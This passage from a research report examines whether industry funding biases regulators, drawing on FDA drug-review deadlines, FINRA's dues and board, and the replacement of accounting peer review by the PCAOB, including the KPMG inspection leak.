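| Carpenter and colleagues | 337, submitted 1993–2006 | Boxed warnings, withdrawals, safety alerts, discontinued dosage forms | Yes, except for discontinued forms |
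| Schick, Miller and colleagues | 219, submitted from November 1997 and launched before 2010 | Boxed warnings for 30 drugs, withdrawals of 11 | No |
| Study in Patient Care Online | 222, approved 2001–2010 | 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications, 3 withdrawals | Yes |

The FDA officials had better access to the records, but they were judging their own agency's decisions. Their study leaves out drugs submitted in the first five years of the fee program, and it could easily have missed a real effect because it had only 11 withdrawals. The bunching is well established. Its link to harm is plausible but unsettled, and the sevenfold figure for withdrawals deserves little weight.

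The estimates may also be out of date, because the FDA began to follow the deadlines less strictly in 2008 and most novel drugs have had longer reviews since the 2012 renewal. The agency still met all 12 of its review goals for fiscal 2022, by its own account. It can also avoid some last-minute decisions, because a major new submission from a company during a review can extend the deadline by three months.

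### Regulators also rush before holidays

Drug regulators hurry even when no fee agreement requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that 15% of American approvals came in December, about twice the average for other months. December's share was 21% in a sample covering the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

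The FDA's fee goals can't easily explain a December peak, because the review period for each drug starts when the company applies. The FDA's annual count of approvals can't easily explain it either, because it ends in September. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators want to finish pending work before a break. They also found more reports of adverse effects for drugs approved in these rushes, after adjusting for the type of disease and other differences.

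Cohen and colleagues think that regulators in a hurry lean toward approval because everyone can see how many drugs they approve, while harm may take years to appear. Patient groups as well as companies usually press regulators to approve drugs. If the researchers are right, some of the harm from rushed reviews has little to do with who funds the regulator. But they couldn't observe how much the drugs helped patients, so they don't claim that the rushed approvals did more harm than good.

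### Faster reviews and adverse reactions

Mary Olson, an economist at Tulane University, studied the speed of the whole review rather than its final weeks. Her 2008 study covered 310 drugs approved from 1990 to 2001 and 96,751 reports of serious adverse reactions to them in their first two years on the market. According to AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a review that was 10 months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more reactions that led to hospitalization or death.

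After Olson controlled for review speed, user fees had little association with adverse reactions. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that fees make reviewers friendlier to the companies that pay them, but it isn't decisive. A reviewer who wanted to please a company might ask fewer questions and finish sooner, and controlling for speed would then hide the leniency.

Faster reviews could also lead to more adverse reactions even if their quality did not drop. When most new medicines reached other countries first, American doctors could learn from foreign patients' experience. Faster reviews probably gave them less time to do so.

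Simple comparisons of drugs approved before and after 1992 don't settle whether user fees and review deadlines affect drug safety. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings. Frank and colleagues later reported more boxed warnings and withdrawals in the era of faster approval, in a study publicized by PNHP, a physicians' advocacy group. Even if the two studies agreed, such comparisons couldn't separate the effects of staffing, deadlines and fees, which all changed together in 1992.

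Any harm has to be weighed against the benefit of getting useful drugs sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the fee law was worth $11 billion to $13 billion to drug producers. In work published in final form in 2008, they estimated that the overall gain from faster access was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000.

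By these figures, the law did much more good than harm. But the estimate of harm leaves out drugs that stayed on the market with risks a slower review might have caught. The estimate of the gain is converted from economic value, so it depends on buyers knowing what the drugs were worth, which is less likely if the evidence behind an approval is weak. The calculation supports faster reviews rather than industry funding, since Congress could have paid for the same reviewers with taxes.

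### Weaker evidence and a friendlier agency

The FDA now approves many drugs through programs that require less evidence at first or speed up the process. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, reports that the average number of approvals with priority review has more than doubled since 1992. More than one in ten new drugs received accelerated approval, which lets the FDA rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor shrinkage, before anyone knows whether patients live longer or feel better.

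Congress wrote several of these programs into law, though they may look like favors to the companies that pay the fees. The 1997 and 2012 laws that renewed the fees also created or expanded faster routes to approval. Industry may have gained more from influencing those laws than from any change in reviewers' attitudes.

Accelerated approval often leaves safety questions open. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026) followed 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a warning, but only two left the market for safety reasons. Safety actions affected 26 of the 33 drugs that later earned traditional approval and six of the 11 that left the market, so they were not a sign that a drug had failed. The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approvals.

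The best-known recent dispute concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA gave accelerated approval in 2021. According to the advocacy group Doctors for America, the agency relied on an unvalidated surrogate endpoint and approved the drug despite its outside advisers' concerns. Either a friendlier attitude to companies or pressure from patients with few other treatments could explain the decision.

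Direct evidence about the FDA's attitude is mostly testimony. Michael Carome of the consumer group Public Citizen told POGO, a government watchdog, that fees had made the agency more protective of industry. David Kessler, the commissioner who helped establish the fees, said they had made the agency stronger on balance but warned of "subtle biases." Both men had taken part in the debate for years, and neither opinion can show how reviewers would have judged the same drugs without fees.

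### Why Europe and Britain don't settle the question

Some drug regulators depend more on industry fees than the FDA does. In a 2022 investigation for the *BMJ*, the journalist Maryanne Demasi put industry's share of the budget at 89% for the European Medicines Agency and 86% for Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), against 65% for the FDA's work on human drugs. If fees alone made regulators lenient, the European and British agencies should be more lenient than the FDA.

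It is hard to test whether fee income speeds up reviews by comparing agencies, because they differ in many other ways, including staff and total budget. Lexchin (2008), in *Drug Approval Times and User Fees*, names a lack of resources as a major cause of slow approvals. Review targets also do not consistently get shorter as fee income rises. The target for a standard review is 210 days in Europe and 300 at the FDA, but 360 at Japan's regulator, which Demasi reports gets 85% of its budget from industry.

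Safety records are also hard to compare between countries. Companies apply to different agencies at different times, and a regulator that decides later can learn from problems found elsewhere. A warning in one country may also prompt a withdrawal in another, regardless of how well the second regulator reviewed the drug.

Even trends within one country can be ambiguous. According to *How safe are new drugs?*, the share of new drugs in Canada that later left the market did not change between those approved in the early 1990s and the late 2000s. Yet reports of adverse reactions rose by 799% from 1998 to 2011, while prescriptions rose by 107%. Canada may have become better at detecting harm while its reviews before approval became less strict, but the figures are also consistent with no change in either.

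### What would separate the effects

Congress could test the effect of staffing by paying for extra reviewers in some FDA review divisions with public funds while keeping their deadlines the same. To test the effect of deadlines, the agency could allow three more months to review a random selection of applications, then compare the later safety records of these drugs and the rest. The comparison would require many drugs or many years, because withdrawals are rare.

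A friendlier attitude would be harder to detect. As in the Gujarat back-checks, the FDA could have outsiders, in this case reviewers from outside the fee system, judge a random sample of applications without knowing the agency's decision. They would need the same evidence, legal standard and time. If they rejected more drugs than the FDA did, including drugs it had approved well before the deadline, neither a staff shortage nor a rush would be a good explanation. Fees would then be a more likely one, although other differences between the two groups of reviewers might still account for the gap.

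Even if user fees have made the FDA friendlier to drug companies, it does not risk losing them to a competitor as credit rating agencies risk losing their clients, because a company whose drug it rejects has no other US agency to go to.

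## FINRA and regulation funded by its members

US brokerage firms, like drug companies, cannot choose which overseer they pay, but they are also members of theirs and elect part of its board. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body with legal power to write and enforce rules for its industry members. It oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 brokers and other registered staff, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report*.

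FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It receives no government funding. But Congress requires securities traders to join a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains.

A firm can still escape FINRA by giving up brokerage and working only as an investment adviser, which FINRA does not regulate. Senator Hagerty (2026), a Republican from Tennessee, points out in a letter to FINRA's chief executive that the number of FINRA firms fell by 34% between 2006 and 2023, while the number of SEC-registered advisers rose by 47%. Few brokers seem to have left with the firms, since the number of registered representatives fell by only about 4%. Mergers probably explain much of the decline in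 firms.

### What FINRA can do, and what the SEC can stop

FINRA examines firms, investigates complaints and punishes violations. In 2025 it barred 187 people from the industry and suspended 235. It also suspended four firms, expelled one, and ordered firms and brokers to pay customers $17.1 million in restitution.

FINRA must file changes to its rules and fees with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. Some changes need the SEC's approval, while others take effect on filing, though the SEC can suspend them afterward. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* lists ten notices and orders issued between October 15 and November 23, 2026. Six concerned changes that took effect immediately, mostly on technical matters such as overnight trading. The SEC approved two others and opened proceedings on whether to reject a change to the arbitration rules.

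A firm or broker that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, went to court before completing those steps. FINRA had accused it of misappropriating more than $54.5 million from customers, according to Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*. A FINRA panel ordered Alpine expelled and told it to pay restitution and stop charging unfair prices. Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling Continued Challenges to FINRA Authority* explains that Alpine's appeal to the council suspended the expulsion, but not the order to stop charging those prices.

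In early 2023 FINRA alleged that Alpine had violated that order and began a faster proceeding to expel it. Alpine sued, arguing that the government had given too much power to a private body. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA may not expel a firm before the SEC can review the decision, but FINRA kept its other enforcement powers. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, leaving that ruling in place, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* (2026). The appeals court was considering a preliminary injunction, so it did not decide whether FINRA's structure is constitutional.

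### A board with a narrow public majority

FINRA's board has 12 seats for public governors, 10 for industry and one for the chief executive, FINRA said when it announced four new appointments. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) shows that some of these seats belong to small and mid-sized firms. The board appoints the public governors, so the industry has a say in choosing them.

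The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA), whose members represent investors in disputes with brokers, has argued that many public governors have industry ties. Its president at the time called the result "a de facto industry board," according to InvestmentNews' *PIABA accuses Finra of conflicts of interest*. Financial Advisor's *SEC Hires TIAA General Counsel In Midst Of TIAA Sales Investigations* reports FINRA's reply that all governors must act objectively and need to understand the issues before them.

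The public majority dates from a scandal in the 1990s, when NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market. Academics noticed that Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept trading costs high. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to enforce some of its rules and that dealers had too much influence over it. NASD agreed to 14 reforms, including more public representation.

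In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it replace the public majority on its board with an industry majority. Industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two on a board of 13 to 20, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), though the audit committee would keep its public majority. The SEC took comments until December 4. FINRA argues that the board would gain expertise and that selling Nasdaq in 2006 removed the conflicts behind the 1996 reforms. The sale did remove the conflict of owning a market while policing it, but member firms still pay for FINRA and want it to be cheap and undemanding. The change would give them more votes on its budget and regulatory policy.

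According to Bureaucracy Times, FINRA also says that its staff control enforcement decisions and that members have no part in judging cases. Yet FINRA's 2025 annual report states that representatives of firms can serve as adjudicators in some disciplinary matters.

### Dues that rise with the industry's income

FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects $1,623.4 million in operating revenue.

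| Source | What the payment depends on | 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fees | A firm's revenue, trading and number of brokers | $1,089.2 million |
| User fees | Use of services such as exams, registration, advertising reviews and arbitration | $420.3 million |
| Contract work | Services for exchanges and other regulators | $113.9 million |
| Fines | Violations | None assumed |

Three charges make up most of FINRA's regulatory fees. Each year, firms pay a Gross Income Assessment based on their previous year's revenue, excluding commodities, and a Personnel Assessment based on how many registered representatives they have. The rate per representative is lower for larger firms. Firms also pay a monthly Trading Activity Fee on their transactions.

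A firm owes these fees whatever FINRA's examiners find. But the formula gives FINRA a financial interest in heavy trading, since a rule that discouraged trading would reduce its income. That interest is probably weak, because FINRA can ask to raise its rates after a bad year and may have to return any surplus.

FINRA earns about $110 million from contracts with other regulators, mainly exchanges run by companies such as Nasdaq, NYSE and Cboe, which hire it to watch for misconduct on their markets. Dissatisfied payers can withdraw this income more easily than the rest of FINRA's income, because exchanges could do more of the work themselves, but it makes up only 7% of operating revenue.

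### Why FINRA keeps fines out of its budget

A regulator funded by fines would lose money whenever firms behaved better. It would have reason to pursue rich firms that settle quickly, even if a bankrupt fraudster had done more harm. It might also prefer a fine to a ban, which brings in nothing, or to restitution, which goes to the customer. Dues avoid these incentives because firms pay them even in a year without violations.

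FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, less than 5% of its operating revenue, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. It sets no target for fines and does not consider them when it sets pay. The board or its finance committee must approve any use of the money, and can do so only for certain purposes, such as new technology, training, investor education or rebuilding reserves.

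This separation is only partial. In 2025, FINRA spent $84.9 million on eligible projects, of which $74.2 million came from fines and $10.7 million from its reserves and surplus. Without the fines, it would have had to find the $74.2 million elsewhere. Fines therefore leave FINRA with more in reserve, and the board can return money to members when reserves grow too large. Part of the benefit goes to the industry, as with the FCA's fines in Britain.

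FINRA also collected over four times as much in fines as it ordered in restitution. It says restitution is its highest priority but is often impractical. Without data on customers' losses in each case, the totals can't show whether FINRA could have recovered more for them.

### A fee increase followed by rebates

In January 2025 the SEC approved a FINRA plan to raise annual fees in stages through 2029, by $450 million, according to Hagerty. Trading and industry revenue then exceeded FINRA's expectations. FINRA returned $50 million of 2024 fees to its members in 2025, and another $100 million of 2025 fees in March 2026.

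FINRA (2026) told firms that its nonprofit status and financial principles may require it to return a large surplus. Each firm got back its $1,200 minimum fee, plus a share of the remaining money in proportion to its other regulatory fees. The minimum fees for about 3,200 firms total less than $4 million, so most of the rebate went to the firms that had paid the most.

Investor lawyers wanted the money to go to customers who had won arbitration awards against brokers but had never been paid. Brokerage contracts commonly send disputes to arbitration run by FINRA, and a broker that loses may be out of business or have no money. About $80 million in awards went unpaid between 2020 and 2024, according to testimony described in Financial Advisor's *Critics Slam Finra's Industry Tilt At House Hearing* (2026). The second rebate alone would have covered that amount, but the firms that paid the surplus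 are mostly not the ones that owe the awards.

Hagerty complained about the cost to firms, writing that FINRA's average pay and benefits had reached $233,500 per employee in 2023, against about $160,000 in the financial industry. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the industry figure covers only basic earnings. He also argued that FINRA had justified the increase partly by SEC rule proposals that the SEC later withdrew. But according to its budget summary, FINRA cut planned operating expenses by about 10% for 2026, and its fees in 2025 were close to their lowest share of members' revenue in at least 15 years.

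Both complaints came up at a House hearing on March 5, 2026. Jennifer Shaw, PIABA's executive director, said investors win fewer than 30% of arbitration hearings. An investor advocate called FINRA's program to revise its rules a "path towards securities industry appeasement," according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026). Republican members objected that FINRA can end a career without following the transparency laws that bind federal agencies. Britton (2026) reports in *House Subcommittee Considers Bill to Fold FINRA into SEC* that the committee was considering a bill to transfer FINRA's responsibilities to the SEC.

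FINRA answered that it protects investors at no cost to taxpayers and aims to run a fair arbitration forum. It could burden firms with paperwork and still be too lenient with brokers who cheat their customers, so criticism from both sides doesn't show that FINRA has found the right balance.

### Whether FINRA is too lenient

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) provides the most detailed evidence on repeat misconduct, covering all registered US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offense, but many soon found work at another firm in the industry.

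FINRA could have barred more of these advisers, so the results are consistent with leniency. But the study counts some customer disputes that firms settled without FINRA finding a violation. It also doesn't compare FINRA with a publicly funded regulator, which might have let the same advisers stay.

Brokers can also ask arbitrators to expunge, or delete, a customer's complaint from FINRA's public records. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting Misconduct*, found that brokers who had won an expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. This suggests that arbitrators removed information investors could have used, though it doesn't prove that they were wrong in any given case, because the average broker has no complaints to delete. FINRA tightened the process in 2023, and many requests now need the unanimous agreement of three randomly selected arbitrators.

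Shaw's 30% figure is weaker evidence of bias in arbitration, since firms may settle the strongest claims before a hearing. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, another study by Egan and colleagues, provides a better test. FINRA's system generates a random list of arbitrators, and each side strikes names it doesn't want. Across roughly 9,000 cases, industry-friendly arbitrators were about 40% more likely to be selected than consumer-friendly ones. Firms appear before arbitrators repeatedly and learn who favors them, while most customers bring only one case. Because this advantage comes from how the parties choose arbitrators, it would remain if taxpayers paid for the forum.

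Critics also suspect that FINRA goes easier on its largest firms, which pay the most in fees. *The SEC and the Financial Industry* (Gadinis, 2012) found such a pattern at the SEC, a government agency. In cases against large brokerage firms, the SEC was more likely to act against the company without holding any individual responsible, and it tended to give the firms' employees lighter sanctions. Membership fees would not be the obvious explanation for the same pattern at FINRA, because large firms also have better lawyers and it is harder to trace a decision inside them to one person.

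### When members want a strict overseer

Onnig Dombalagian, a law professor at Tulane University, defended self-regulation at the March hearing partly by arguing that firms have a reputational interest in upholding standards. The argument is strongest where one member's failure hurts all the others, as in nuclear power.

In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They pay for it and lend it experienced staff, who help its teams inspect other companies' plants about every two years. INPO keeps its grades from the public but discusses them with the industry's chief executives, so managers of a badly run plant are embarrassed in front of their peers. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes the system.

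Reactor operators have good reason to want harsh inspections of one another, because another serious accident could turn the public against every plant. Federal law also makes all operators share the damages from a major accident once the plant's own insurance runs out, which could cost them more than $100 million per reactor.

Even so, peer pressure had limits. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's opinion counted for more after the shutdown. Its president sent the plant's owner a scathing assessment, and the owner's two top executives left soon afterward.

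The US chemical industry tried self-regulation without such enforcement. After a gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical makers adopted a safety and environmental program called Responsible Care, which had no outside inspections or real penalties in its early years. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than nonmembers. Because the companies shared a reputation, they had reason to promise improvement, but each could benefit while leaving the expense to others.

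Members are therefore most likely to support a strict overseer when one member's failure would hurt the rest more than compliance does, and when the overseer can punish those who don't do their part. A credible threat of government action also makes them more likely to support one. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005), by Peter DeMarzo and colleagues, presents a model in which an SRO that serves its members enforces too little, but becomes stricter to keep the government from stepping in.

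Brokerage firms only partly meet these conditions. FINRA can punish them and the SEC can intervene, but a broker that cheats a customer harms its rivals much less than a reactor accident would harm other nuclear operators, and some rivals may gain the customers it loses. Advocates at the hearing estimated that a fund to pay uncollected awards could cost about $23 per broker a year. With 630,000 brokers, that would raise $14.5 million, close to the average $16 million in awards left unpaid each year from 2020 to 2024. If firms thought unpaid awards seriously damaged the industry's reputation, they would have good reason to set up the fund themselves.

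## How US auditors lost the power to regulate themselves

Since the 1930s, US law has required an outside accounting firm to audit every listed company's accounts each year. The company hires and pays this auditor, although the audit exists to protect investors. Until 2002, accounting firms also financed the body that oversaw them. Unlike brokerage firms, which must by law pay FINRA's fees, accounting firms could refuse to pay their overseer, and they refused in 2000.

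### Firms that reviewed one another

In 1977 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether the government should regulate accountants, after a series of audit failures and the discovery that companies had hidden foreign bribes from their auditors. To head off legislation, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's trade association, set up its own peer review program. Firms that audited listed companies joined the institute's SEC Practice Section, and other accountants examined their quality controls every three years.

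Most firms chose their own reviewer. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, studied 1,001 peer reviews, and in 914 of them the firm under review picked a single firm to review it. The AICPA forbade two firms to review each other. Reviewers interviewed staff and checked a sample of the paperwork from past audits. They normally skipped any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, which excluded many of the audits most likely to have gone wrong.

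A five-member Public Oversight Board (POB) monitored the program on the public's behalf. About 1,200 accounting firms paid for the board through their dues to the SEC Practice Section. The POB's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) describes the board's independence as assured by its power to set its own budget and appoint its own members. But the board had no legal power to make the firms pay that budget.

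### The firms refuse to pay

In December 1999 the SEC's chief accountant asked the POB to investigate whether large accounting firms were obeying the rules on independence, which restrict auditors' investments in their clients. A few weeks later, the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations. The POB began planning special reviews of the eight largest firms.

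On May 3, 2000, the director of the SEC Practice Section wrote to the POB that the section would not authorize payment for the special reviews until both bodies had decided to go ahead with them and all parties had agreed on a work plan (Brumbeloe, 2000). The profession maintained that it had only suspended the money. An AICPA official soon said that funding was fully restored, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Renews Push for More Oversight of Auditors* (2000).

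But the special reviews never went ahead. According to a letter from the SEC's chief accountant (SEC, 2000), several of the firms and the AICPA cut off the funding, so the SEC's staff negotiated a more limited program with the firms. The POB made little progress with that program. In January 2002 it was still waiting for documents it had requested from the firms the previous July.

After Enron collapsed, SEC Chairman Harvey Pitt proposed a new overseer for auditors. He had discussed the plan with the AICPA and the largest firms, but not with the Public Oversight Board (POB). On January 21, 2002, Bowsher (2002), the POB's chairman, told Pitt that its members had voted unanimously the day before to dissolve it. Pitt (2002) replied that Bowsher was wrong to assume the new structure had no place for the POB, and urged him to reconsider. The POB closed on May 1.

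The POB's exclusion from those talks was the immediate reason for the vote. The final report also cites the 2000 refusal to pay, the stalled reviews, and more than a year of objections from the AICPA and the firms to giving the POB a formal charter.

### Enron, WorldCom and a new law

Enron, an energy trading company, announced in November 2001 that it would correct its accounts back to 1997, and went bankrupt the next month. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services and later admitted shredding documents related to its Enron work.

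Another large firm, Deloitte & Touche, was finishing a peer review of Andersen. It extended the review to more audits by the Houston office responsible for Enron, but left out the Enron audits because of the rule on lawsuits. Deloitte then gave Andersen an unmodified opinion, meaning it had found no serious weaknesses. The POB's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review and agreed with the result. Andersen had many other clients, so Deloitte could have been right about Andersen's usual work, but its opinion could not reassure investors who were worried about the Enron audits.

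Bowsher told the Senate in March 2002 that critics had come to see peer review as "clubby" and that a new regulator must be totally independent of the profession. The POB recommended funding the regulator through fees on listed companies, so that accountants could not withhold the money again. By June there were three rival plans, according to Investment Executive's *SEC proposes new board to oversee auditors* (2002), which all gave people from outside the profession a majority on the board but differed on how to finance it.

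Later that month WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen had also audited, disclosed that it had wrongly treated $3.8 billion of expenses as investments. Congress had been divided over how far to go, but it passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act within five weeks, by 99 to 0 in the Senate. President Bush signed it on July 30, 2002.

### A levy on companies instead of audit firms

The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit body with legal power over the auditors of listed companies. It writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and punishes violations. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years.

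The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five full-time members and must approve its rules and budget. Two members must be certified public accountants, according to the SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2002). The act allows no more than two, so accountants can never be a majority.

| | Peer review and the POB | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines an audit firm | Other accountants | The PCAOB's own staff |
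| Who chooses the examiner | Usually the firm under review | The PCAOB |
| Who pays | Audit firms | Mainly listed companies and broker-dealers, by law |
| Who controls the overseer's money | The POB set its budget, but the firms could withhold payment | The SEC approves the budget and the levy |
| What the public learns | An overall opinion and any significant weaknesses | Faults in individual audits, but no overall grade |

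Listed companies pay the compulsory levy in proportion to their market value. Broker-dealers have also paid it since Congress put their auditors under the PCAOB's authority in 2010. Audit firms pay only registration and annual fees, which are meant to cover the cost of handling their applications and reports. The fines the PCAOB collects go to scholarships for accounting students, not to its own budget.

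Unlike most such arrangements, this one charges the levy to the companies being audited instead of the audit firms being overseen. An audit firm that resents an inspection therefore has no payment to withhold. The companies still have an interest in how strict inspections are, because stricter ones can make their audits more expensive.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act left companies paying their own auditors. It moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors and banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. But the committee is still part of the client and can replace the auditor. The researchers in Gujarat checked auditors' work and also took away the client's choice of auditor, but Sarbanes–Oxley only provided for the checks.

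### Peer reviews were more informative than critics claimed

If audit firms had simply been doing each other favors in peer review, clients would have had no reason to act on the results. Hilary and Lennox tested whether clients did so, using reviews issued between 1997 and 2003. The reviews were less lenient than their 95.9% rate of unmodified opinions suggests. More than half of those opinions disclosed at least one significant weakness, and only 453 of the 1,001 firms got a completely clean result.

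In the year after a clean opinion, firms' client numbers rose by 3.5% on average. They fell by 0.3% after an unmodified opinion that disclosed weaknesses, and by 6.8% after one of the two worst grades. The opinions did not match client gains and losses in the year before, which suggests that clients did not already know which firms were bad. Clients also responded only to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves. However, the result for the worst grades is based on only 41 firms.

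Hilary and Lennox also found signs of bias. Reviewers were more lenient toward firms they did not compete with. Teams that the AICPA appointed were harsher than other reviewers, though there were only 14 such reviews. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found that firms were more likely to change reviewers after getting one of the worst grades. A reviewer who wanted repeat business therefore had a reason to be lenient, much like a rating agency.

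The PCAOB seems to have found the old peer reviews useful. Of the firms it inspected in 2004 that had an earlier peer review, 12.2% had received one of the two worst grades, compared with 2.9% in 2005 and none in 2006 or 2007. This suggests that the PCAOB inspected the weakest firms first.

Clients reacted less to the PCAOB's reports. Lennox and Pittman examined 545 of them issued by the end of 2007 and found that the number of faults did not predict whether a firm gained or lost clients. By law, the PCAOB keeps its criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. Lennox and Pittman conclude that clients ignored the reports because of this secrecy and the lack of an overall grade. If the law limits what an independent overseer may publish, it can tell the public less than a conflicted one.

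Some evidence points the other way. Gunny and Zhang, whose work Lennox and Pittman review, found that clients' reported earnings were of lower quality where the PCAOB had reported violations of accounting rules. They found no significant link between earnings quality and peer reviews.

### Inspections changed how auditors worked

Inspections can improve audits even if clients never read the reports. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) examines audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. An auditor that finds a material weakness in these controls must issue an adverse opinion. Adverse opinions had become rarer before 2010, and the SEC suspected that auditors were missing problems.

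DeFond and Lennox measured how often inspectors criticized each audit firm's work on internal controls, then followed the firm's later opinions for fiscal years 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected every firm in a given year. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 5.2% for a firm at the 90th percentile of criticism and 2.0% for one at the 10th.

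After inspectors criticized them, auditors were more likely to give adverse opinions to companies whose accounts did turn out to contain material errors, which suggests they weren't just being more cautious to satisfy the inspectors. Audit fees also rose at the firms the PCAOB inspects every year, which is consistent with auditors doing more work. The main weakness of this evidence is that the PCAOB inspects every US firm with listed clients, so there was no uninspected group for comparison.

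Gipper, Leuz and Maffett tested whether PCAOB inspections made companies' accounts more credible, using the fact that the PCAOB inspected most foreign auditors of US-listed companies later than most American ones. If inspections did add credibility, share prices should have reacted more strongly to unexpectedly high or low earnings. DeFond and Lennox report that Gipper and colleagues found such an increase after a company's auditor was inspected. Because the inspections began at different times, a single event such as the passage of Sarbanes–Oxley is a poor explanation for the increase. However, the test measures investors' trust, and investors might have trusted inspected auditors more than was warranted.

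The raw inspection results are harder to interpret. PCAOB inspectors found 31% of 4,668 audits by the largest US firms deficient between 2009 and 2022, but only 37 of the inspected audits led to a major correction of the client's accounts, according to a count by the audit industry's Center for Audit Quality, published by NACD, an association of company directors. The industry argues, fairly, that a deficiency isn't a failed audit, but an auditor that skips a test may never discover that the accounts were wrong. The 31% also can't be applied to all audits, because the PCAOB doesn't choose the audits it inspects at random.

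Together, these studies suggest that inspections achieve something. They do not isolate the effect of the levy, because Congress changed the inspectors, the source of funding and the penalties at the same time.

### How KPMG learned which audits inspectors would check

Although the PCAOB no longer needed the accounting firms' money, it still had to hire people who understood audits. Lennox and Pittman note that its early inspectors had an average of 12 years' experience in public accounting. The firms also remained the obvious next employer for many of its staff.

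KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had been doing badly in inspections. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year. A colleague still at the PCAOB sent him more information before joining KPMG herself. Over the next two years, another PCAOB employee, who hoped for a job at KPMG, leaked the PCAOB's plans for the 2016 and 2017 inspections.

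The leaked lists of audits due for inspection let KPMG staff go back over the paperwork for some of them before inspectors saw it. Inspectors check only a few audits and assume that the others are similar, but they can't rely on that assumption if the firm knows in advance which ones they will check. In February 2017 a KPMG partner learned that one of her audits was on the list and reported the leak. KPMG dismissed the head of its US audit practice and several others. In 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training exams.

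The case shows how a firm can influence an overseer it doesn't fund. KPMG was able to get the plans because it had jobs to offer. The leak came after the period DeFond and Lennox studied, so it doesn't undermine their results.

### Independence from auditors, dependence on politicians

The PCAOB depends on the SEC for its independence from the accounting firms, and the president appoints the SEC's members. This has caused trouble from the start. A divided SEC chose the first board in October 2002 amid allegations that it had withheld relevant information, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2002). The board's chairman, William Webster, and the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, both resigned within weeks. Congress had let the SEC remove PCAOB members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, so the SEC can now remove them at will.

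The SEC is itself open to pressure from Congress. In April 2000, while the SEC was pushing for stricter rules on auditors, the House Committee on Commerce sent SEC Chairman Arthur Levitt a letter warning of possible hearings on how the agency oversaw the profession. Levitt later said he took this as a threat to the SEC's independence.

In May 2025 the House passed a plan to abolish the PCAOB and give its duties to the SEC, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate parliamentarian ruled in June that the plan did not belong in a budget bill, and the Senate dropped it. In July the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins.

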